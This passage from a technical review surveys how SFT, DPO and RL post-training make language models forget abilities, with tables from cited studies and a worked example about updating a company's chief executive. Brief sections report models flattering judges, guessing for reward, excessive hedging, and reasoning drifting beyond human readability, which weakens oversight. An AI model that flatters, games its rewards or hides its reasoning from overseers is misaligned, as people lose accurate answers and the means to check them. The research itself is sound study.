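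In InstructGPT, by contrast, the largest model lost the most on SQuADv2, DROP, translation and HellaSwag. RLHF without pre-training text lowered SQuADv2 scores by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion.

The disagreement is probably due in part to the choice of tests. Many of the tests Bai and colleagues used were multiple choice, with the options written into the prompt, a format they say helps large models. Their large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. InstructGPT's largest losses and the losses in Joshi's SFT experiments were also on written answers. Bai and colleagues add that their feedback data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better.

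Some of the improvement from RLHF came from making existing abilities easier to use. Bai and colleagues ran RLHF for conversation on models already fine-tuned on Python code. The large models became better at programming, although the feedback contained very little code. However, adding a suitable prompt to the model without RLHF worked slightly better than RLHF did.

They also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so stopping a run at half the reward gain would leave only a quarter of the divergence. If divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, the last part of an RLHF run causes the most forgetting for the reward it adds.

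Later models also lost abilities to preference tuning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024) found moderate forgetting from RLHF, and that averaging the weights of different models reduced it.

### DPO compared with SFT

The most direct evidence on DPO comes from Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), who built a set of tests called *CapTrack* at Thomson Reuters. They took seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that were already assistants, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them on legal or medical material. Each model was trained for one pass through either 60,000 written answers with SFT or 126,000 preference pairs with DPO. They then measured 52 quantities on 28 existing benchmarks, including knowledge, reasoning, refusals, answer length and tool use.

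Scores fell by an average of 12.66% with SFT and 2.43% with DPO. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. In a second comparison, which gave both methods the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, the fall with DPO was 2.71%, so differences in those settings don't explain the gap.

The average counts changes in style as forgetting. SFT made the Llama models' answers 36% less wordy and cut their use of lists, tables and similar formatting by 41%. Some users would welcome these changes, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that not every change is harmful. But SFT also did clearer damage, lowering scores for knowledge and skills by 11.3% in the Gemma models, mainly in mathematics and programming, and scores for instruction following by 13.5% in the Llama models.

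DPO also weakened some abilities. Performance in other languages fell by about 9% in some models, compared with up to 29.4% with SFT. The Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. Using a larger model or a particular model family did not reliably prevent forgetting. In a smaller test, GRPO caused an average loss similar to DPO's, but some models became noticeably worse at following formats and procedures.

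Applying DPO after SFT repaired some of the damage SFT had done, reducing the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. The size of this recovery suggests that SFT had suppressed the ability more than erased it.

*Thomson* (2026), an account of adapting large models, gives similar advice. Its developers found that SFT could quickly degrade general abilities even when they mixed in general data, and that DPO was much more robust. The name suggests that the work also comes from Thomson Reuters, so it may not be independent evidence.

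*MetaGDPO* (2025) attributes such results to the reference model, which acts as an anchor, while SFT has nothing to hold it near the original. The anchor has a limit that Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) give in *Style-Debiased DPO*. At the optimum, if training raises the average reward by $\Delta r$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

because a larger penalty would leave the new model worse off than the old one. With a gain of 2 points and $\beta$ at 0.1, the divergence can be as large as 20. In the last row of the Halden table, it is only about 1.22 if the probability that Okafor and Marchetti lose all goes to Lindqvist. So the bound alone guarantees little. The anchor may still matter in practice: SimPO, the preference loss that forgot about as much as SFT in Shenfeld's chemistry test, has no reference model.

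DPO therefore seems to cause less forgetting than SFT at ordinary settings, but the evidence comes mainly from one group. In their main runs, Thede and colleagues used one learning rate per method, chosen to give similar performance on the legal and medical tasks. They did not search for the SFT settings that best preserve old abilities. Joshi and colleagues showed how much such a search can change the result, but they compared SFT with SDFT and GRPO, not with DPO.

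DPO also can't always replace SFT. It needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss can fall as the gap between their probabilities widens, even if the model doesn't become more likely to produce the preferred one. A trainer might do better to use SFT for new material, then a short DPO stage to restore behaviour.

### SFT and preference tuning in sequence

A deployed assistant has usually had preference tuning already, so updating it by SFT can undo some of that work. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that for some datasets, running DPO and then SFT leaves a gap from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts, because each stage lowers only its own loss.

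Minimising a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses is one solution, but computing both at every step takes more memory and time. The paper's two methods use less of each by taking only one kind of step at a time. ALRIGHT chooses between a DPO step and an SFT step at random, with fixed odds. MAXRIGHT takes the step for whichever loss is further from its best value. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with the two losses weighted equally. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset.

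| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Weighted sum | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.4% | 86.1% |

General knowledge barely changed, but the win rate was about 20 points higher with joint training than with sequential training. Sequential training mostly weakened the behaviour that people prefer, which a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed. The weighted-sum method took up to 58% longer to run, while the alternating methods added little time. These results suggest mixing preference pairs into the SFT stage of an update if the developer still has them.

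Several rounds of preference tuning may also interfere with one another. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies this by applying DPO to different aims in sequence. It compares the probabilities of fixed pairs of answers, so it measures changes in preference rather than the loss of abilities such as mathematics.

### Saved pairs and fresh pairs

Standard DPO is offline, meaning the preference pairs stay the same while the model changes. In an online version, the current model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and training continues on the new pairs. If on-policy data limit forgetting, the online version should cause less of it.

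The evidence for this is indirect. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and RLHF models about once a week, using fresh judgements of the latest models' answers. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, and a controlled experiment with the same amount of data supported the benefit. But this experiment used RLHF rather than DPO and measured conversation quality, not forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that approximately on-policy data can be enough, but they tested this using SFT on correct answers.

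None of these experiments isolates the effect of new preference pairs on DPO. A proper test would compare two runs with the same starting model, questions and judge, one trained on saved pairs and the other on new pairs. It would measure how much each run's performance drops on prior tasks when both have improved equally on the new task.

Fresh pairs can also cause likelihood displacement, because two answers from the same model are often alike, and Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs cause the most displacement. Their analysis covers pairs from the current model and from elsewhere. A trainer who samples new pairs should therefore discard those whose answers differ too little, and track the probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss.

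### Preferring a true answer and learning a new fact

Preference tuning can make a model more likely to give a true answer it has already learned. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of them, the SFT model to 27%, and the RLHF model without pre-training text to 75%. The contractors had compared answers to a broad mix of ordinary requests, so RLHF probably didn't teach the model these particular facts. It more likely raised the probability of accurate answers relative to familiar errors.

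The same training encouraged abstention. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 94% of the RLHF model's answers were true, but only 59% were both true and informative. More than a third were true mainly because they contained little information. InstructGPT could also hedge too much on other questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said the result was impossible to predict accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions led contractors to reward caution. Judges can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

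Yamamoto and Kawahara separate storing an updated fact from producing it when asked. They took 8,819 facts that had an old and a new version, such as successive holders of a post, and labeled each version with the period when it was true. They stored both versions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through continued pre-training on paraphrases and questions. They then applied preference tuning, with the correct answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

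| Training | New fact | Old fact for its period | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.5 | 14.7 | 8.6 |
| Continued pre-training | 89.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| The same, then plain DPO | 62.0 | 85.5 | 73.8 |
| The same, then style-debiased DPO | 98.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |

Plain DPO made the model worse because 85.2% of the "rejected" answers were correct and differed from the preferred ones only in length or wording. Training therefore made the model less likely to produce the correct facts as well as the unwanted style.

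The new method first has a judge model check each rejected answer. If the answer is wrong, DPO proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method swaps the preference and gives the pair a lower weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Here $p$ is 0.148 and the weight is 0.17, so in 1,000 pairs, 148 ordinary pairs train the model towards the preferred style and 852 reversed pairs train it away from that style with the same total weight. At the start of training, the effects of style cancel and the difference in facts remains.

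Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the preference stage improved recall of stored facts. However, the preferred answers contained those facts, so the model may have relearned some of them from the answers. They point out that plain DPO used the same correct answers and did not help, but the harm it did could have hidden some learning. The main result comes from one training run, although two other models showed the same ranking of methods. The average score on six general tests fell by only 1.3 points over the whole process. Half of the preference-stage data was general preference pairs, which probably helped.

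Most of the gain came from continued pre-training, which raised accuracy from 8.6% to 88.5% before any preference tuning. DPO has an advantage over RL that relies on the model guessing Marchetti's name, because a preference pair can include the name. But the DPO loss can fall without her name becoming more likely, and the version of knowledge injection that added DPO to supervised training did poorly in Hou's tests. For Halden, the trainer should first teach the name by SFT. If the model still sometimes answers "Okafor", it can then help to add pairs that reject that answer, along with pairs in which Okafor is the right answer to a question about who ran the company before.

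## What reinforcement learning itself erodes

RL usually lowers average scores on earlier abilities very little, but averages can mask specific losses. During RL, a model can lose solutions it found earlier in the same run, its written reasoning can become harder to follow, and it can stop admitting when it doesn't know something.

### Solutions found and lost in the same run

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied RL on a fixed set of problems, drawn at random throughout training. The model can forget how to solve some of these problems even though the task never changes. It trains on answers it writes itself, and once it solves a problem every time, GRPO stops learning from that problem. Updates for other problems can then shift the weights until the model starts to fail on the one it had solved. Training can restore the solution if the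 model still succeeds occasionally, but not if success has become too rare to appear in the answers it samples.

Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting, because the training process itself causes the change in its data. They measure it with two numbers. Let $m(q,t)$ be the share of correct answers to problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^\star(q,t)$ the best share so far. Attained gain and unrecovered loss are then

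$$\mathcal{G}(t)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,0)\big],\qquad \mathcal{F}(t)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,t)\big]$$

and the change in average accuracy is $\mathcal{G}(t)-\mathcal{F}(t)$. Suppose a model trains on three problems.

| Problem | Start | Best during training | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 20% | 70% | 50% |

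Average accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, with an attained gain of 50 points and an unrecovered loss of 20. A developer who saw only the average would miss that the model can no longer solve problem C, which it sometimes solved before any training.

To test whether the changing data alone can cause forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved every answer from a GRPO run that scored above its group's average. They then used SFT to train two fresh copies of the original model on these answers, one in the order RL produced them and the other in shuffled order. Each copy saw every answer once, and the training settings were the same. Each cell below gives the result for the original order, then the shuffled order. Accuracies are percentages, and gains and losses are in points.

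| Task and model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
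| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six cases, most of all for Llama on coding, but it also produced a larger attained gain in each case. In two cases the extra gain outweighed the loss, so pass@1 ended higher, and on the logic puzzles pass@64 was slightly higher too. The order in which RL generates answers therefore seems to help a model learn new solutions while making it worse at keeping old ones.

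Similar forgetting occurred when the researchers kept answers to problems that the model always solved, so a lack of practice on those problems can't be the whole cause. The experiment doesn't show how much of the forgetting in real RL comes from the order of the data, because RL also penalises wrong answers and samples new answers during training.

### Replaying earlier successes

A trainer can't shuffle answers the model hasn't written yet, but can store correct answers and train on them again. Shen and colleagues add an SFT term on stored answers, with a weight of 0.1, to each GRPO update. They replay a problem more often if the model's latest success rate on it was low, and they wait a while before replaying the same problem again. All the stored answers come from the model's own run, whereas replaying pre-training data requires a separate body of text. Each cell gives the result for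 standard RL, then for RL with replay.

| Task and model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
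| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay raised pass@64 in every case and reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight, though pass@1 fell slightly for Llama on coding. Replay also lowered the attained gain in most cases. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it lowered the attained gain by 6.1 points but reduced the unrecovered loss by 13.0 points.

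Unrecovered loss rose only on letter arithmetic, where the model must work out which digit each letter stands for. Under standard RL, the model had learned little there that it could lose, because it stopped learning within about 150 steps. It forgot problems it had solved, its samples no longer contained correct answers to them, and the share of training problems with any learning signal fell to zero. With replay, the model recovered some of the forgotten problems and solved nearly twice as many.

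A KL penalty was less reliable than replay, since it pulls the model towards its starting point and so doesn't protect solutions first found during RL. On mathematics, standard RL collapsed at the two highest learning rates. Adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this, while training with replay stayed stable. Shen and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

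On mathematics and coding, Shen's standard RL runs raised pass@1 but left pass@64 below the original model's. The same pattern started a dispute in 2025 over RLVR, RL with rewards that a program can verify. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reported that RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, and that the model can no longer solve some problems it could solve before.

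The two measures can diverge because pass@k depends heavily on rare successes. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.05%, that chance falls to 3%, although pass@1 on the problem drops by less than 2 percentage points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems like this, where training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one.

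Critics replied that the total hides gains as well as losses. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposed that the range of solvable problems first shrinks and then expands. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that the model learned to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training went on, other problems increasingly became unsolvable, which offset the gain. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, but only very rarely, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

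Most of this evidence came from mathematics and coding, which appear constantly in pre-training data. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead examined tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns. It compared 14 base models with their released post-trained versions on three benchmarks, measuring how much each model gained from extra attempts. With up to 128 attempts, the base model gained more in 36 of 42 comparisons. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B always completed from 0% to 26.0%, but the share it never completed also rose, from 12.4% to 44.0%.

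These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RL, because the released models had also been through other post-training, and the base models had a special prompt and more forgiving software for reading their tool calls. Oh and colleagues therefore ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. They avoided some of that loss by sampling more varied answers on puzzles that the model kept failing and less varied ones on easy puzzles, which brought pass@1 to 61.1% and pass@128 to 69.7%.

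By late 2026 the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Yue and colleagues made. Standard RL often reduces the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts, especially where the base model already solved most of them occasionally. It can also increase that number, as it did on Shen's logic puzzles, where the model began with a pass@1 of 6.5%. The effect inside the model is less clear. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changed the distribution of final outputs rather than the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. The models in Shen's and Oh's experiments had at most 35 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the far longer runs at leading laboratories.

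### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

A reward for the final answer places no direct pressure on the reasoning that comes before it, so RL can change how a model writes. A mild example from Anthropic's Claude models is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge a change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the divergence of the model $\pi$ from human language $P$, averaged over prompts:

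$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Sullivan and Koller prove that RL on final answers sets no upper limit on how far a model's joint distribution over reasoning and answers can drift from human language, because the model can write ever stranger reasoning without losing reward. SFT does set a finite limit as long as the training loss never rises, because the model must then keep giving some minimum probability to the example texts. That limit may still be large, and neither result predicts how much drift an actual run will cause.

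The third theorem is that any cap on drift also limits the reward. Human language includes some wrong answers, but the highest reward goes to a model that never gives one. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37 on the answer alone, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of 1.06. Drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so a cap forces the model to keep making some errors.

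This argument doesn't prove that a model has to write obscurely to be accurate, because it works even if the reasoning stays perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller respond that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that writes human-like faulty reasoning and then gives a correct answer has changed what the words mean. But a model could also write correct reasoning in plain language. The practical evidence for a trade-off between readability and accuracy is stronger. DeepSeek found that penalising mixed languages in its R1 model's reasoning made it more readable but less accurate. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found that rewarding a model for staying in the user's language only partly worked and reduced performance.

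Sullivan and Koller looked for drift by training three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, five times by RL and five times by SFT. Other models then read part of the trained models' reasoning, without the question, and guessed the final answer. RL made the reasoning harder to follow than SFT did for Llama and Gemma, even at similar accuracy, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

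The researchers think drift appears when a model has to find new behaviour. Before training, Qwen already gave a correct answer about 61% of the time but often failed to stop afterwards, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma initially gave correct answers only about 8% and 3% of the time. Models from separate RL runs of Llama also had difficulty following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each drifted in its own direction. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the study covered only three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more ways than its starting accuracy.

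### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing carries no penalty. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with such a reward on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. After training, the models refused to answer between 0% and 16% of unanswerable questions, although the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

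Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusal on those. Three of the models now refused 70–99% of unanswerable questions, while the smallest barely changed on mathematics. Accuracy fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems and by 5 points or less on the other tests. The answerable questions were all in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

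Models that search for information can also come out of RL rarely declining to answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents trained by RL only on answerable questions refused 0.5% of the time. When 20% of the training questions were unanswerable, the refusal rate was 29.3%, and accuracy on the questions the agents did answer rose from 47.4% to 57.8%, but overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 42.5%.

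The most detailed recent study concerns how much to pay a model for a reply that nobody can check. Let "I don't know" earn $b$ and a correct answer earn $r$, and let the model be right with probability $p$ when it answers. Answering pays better on average when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule in seven set-ups, including school mathematics, logic problems and checking programs for bugs. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model relying on the unchecked reply, but in six of the set-ups every run did at some lower ratio. In the mathematics test, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. By the rule, rewarding "I don't know" with 0.8 and a correct answer with 1 would push it to abstain even on problems it usually solves.

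An update on one question also shifts the model's choice between answering and abstaining on others, so a badly chosen reward can change its behaviour everywhere. In one logic task, a probe fitted before RL could still recover the correct verdict from a collapsed model's internal state, so the model had kept the knowledge but no longer output it.

The ratio also needs an upper limit. When the reward for a confirmed bug raised the ratio to 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

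*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being correct, answering has an average reward of $2p-1$, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 50%. A penalty of 4 for wrong answers would raise this threshold from 50% to 80%.

### Confidence and factual accuracy

RL can also distort a model's confidence in its answers. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model's best estimate is that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, but a right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model gives it every time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts calibration after pre-training and SFT. It finds no reason to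 expect calibration after RL or DPO, though its theory doesn't rule it out.

Direct comparisons fit this prediction. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, RL and DPO, and found good calibration after SFT but worse calibration after RL and DPO. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO raised accuracy more than SFT but left the model overconfident, including on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) showed that a trainer can reduce the problem by making the model state its confidence and rewarding it for doing so accurately. RL also doesn't make every confidence signal worse. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence measured over a complete piece of reasoning was most reliable after RL when used to combine several answers.

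The evidence on factual accuracy is mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that four reasoning models trained by SFT and then RL became more accurate on two sets of factual questions, while most models trained by RL alone became less accurate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites other work in which RL often increased false statements even after SFT. By contrast, Ma and Hewitt improved recall by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. The subject of the training questions may explain part of the disagreement, since a reward for solving mathematics does not penalize factual errors.

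### Which losses matter for a knowledge update

For someone updating facts, the most serious loss is the model's willingness to say it doesn't know. Users will ask about events after the training data ends, however recent that data is, and the model should then search or admit ignorance. A model trained only on answerable questions may instead confidently name a former chief executive as the current one, and is less likely to look the answer up. The training set should therefore include questions about appointments the model has no information on, with a reward for saying so. It should also include similar questions the model can answer, or the model may learn to refuse them all.

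Endogenous forgetting could make the model lose some of the facts that RL is meant to strengthen. GRIN partly protects against this by adding a correct answer to each group, which reteaches a fact if the model starts to fail on it, as long as the question is still in use. With ordinary GRPO, replaying earlier correct answers would do the same.

Narrower coverage does little direct harm to factual answers, because a user normally sees one reply and a question such as who runs Halden has only one correct answer. It matters more if the model also writes programs, since a developer can generate many attempts and test them, or if the developer plans further RL, which needs occasional successes to learn from. Language drift is a minor concern for short factual answers, but it becomes important when an update includes long RL runs on hard problems and the developer relies on reading the model's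 reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

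## Limiting forgetting during an update and repairing it afterwards

Besides choosing a training method and a low learning rate, a trainer can limit forgetting by mixing old material into the data, changing what the model learns from, or restricting how much the model can change. A trainer can also repair the model after training ends.

### Replaying old material

Replay adds a second term to the loss to protect existing abilities:

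$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term is computed on old text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of this term. One is the ordinary next-token loss. The other is the forward KL divergence between a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training, which penalises any change in the model's predictions on the old text.

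A firm updating someone else's model rarely has the original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it produced text much like its pre-training data, including the start of a clinical trial report and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested its science and general knowledge. With the KL term, replaying either this generated text or text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, almost eliminated forgetting. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had two new kinds of text to learn. The KL term is therefore the better choice for replay text from another model's training data, though it requires running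 the frozen copy alongside the model.

Replay also permits higher learning rates. In models with 6 million parameters, pre-trained on English and fine-tuned on Spanish, lower rates reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps (about ten times as many at a tenth of the rate). With replay, the models learned Spanish quickly at a high rate and forgot little English. Replay is therefore an alternative to the gentle settings that Joshi and colleagues recommend, although the evidence comes from far smaller models.

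Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter. One of their small models, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but another, trained on 17,000, got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so these may be the hardest to update.

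Replaying old data during an update can even improve learning of the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing in general web text lowered the loss on the new material as much as training on up to 1.87 times more new data would have. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. The benefit was greatest when the new material was rare in pre-training, as recent news always is. If replay takes up 30% of the steps, training needs about 1.4 times as many steps (1/(1 − 0.3)) to cover the same new data.

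### A teacher that has read the answer

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model computes its own probabilities for each next token along that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is usually a larger model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced SDFT, in which the teacher is the same model with an example answer $c$ in its prompt. The objective is

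$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

Suppose the student receives only the question about Halden and writes "The chief executive of Halden is Okafor". The teacher's prompt contains the question, an example answer naming Marchetti and a request to answer in its own words. The teacher and student assign nearly the same probabilities over the first six words, so training changes little there. At the name, the teacher gives Marchetti a high probability and the student does not, so most of the correction falls on the name rather than on the wording.

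The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The student learned less from a frozen teacher because that teacher didn't incorporate the student's improvements, while using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable.

On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with an example answer in its prompt. The prompted model was also closer to the original than a model trained by SFT, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. The table shows the results when Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average of six older tests, in percent.

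| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT and lost at most a point on the older tests. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept each of them under SDFT, but under SFT it began to lose each skill once training moved to the next. However, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT settings by new-task accuracy alone, and Joshi and colleagues later removed much of the gap by choosing those settings more carefully.

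The new facts came from nine Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from the articles, and the teacher received both the article and the answer. The retrieval system always received the right article. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the facts but did not name them.

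| Method | All details correct | Correct, perhaps incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pre-training | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Retrieval | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SDFT nearly matched ideal retrieval, and its lead over SFT was largest on indirect questions, where models trained on new facts usually do badly. The teacher needed the worked answers as well as the article; with the article alone, the first score fell to 75%. The test covers only nine events, and Shenfeld and colleagues report forgetting results for the skills but not for these facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) provides some support. In its main comparison, models taught facts in sequence retained the earlier ones better with on-policy distillation.

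SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter model 7 points better. Student models sometimes copied the teacher's opening, "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed this.

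### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters for facts

The SDFT objective above is a reverse KL, which puts the student's distribution first, but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the forward KL, which puts the teacher's first. Tang and Yang (2026) show in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* that the choice between the two largely determines whether the student learns facts.

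The experiments tested factual learning with random lookup tables, because no rule can reveal a missing entry, and skill learning with branching calculations that used known tables. In four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, reverse-KL distillation from a teacher with the skill raised accuracy on new kinds of branching calculation to 79.1%, compared with 0.7% in a control. Distillation from a teacher that had learned extra tables gave only 13.1% accuracy on those tables, and 0.5% when a calculation needed several of them. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL restored much of the factual learning, whether the student or the teacher generated the answers. On real tests, reverse-KL distillation raised competition mathematics scores by 6.47 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

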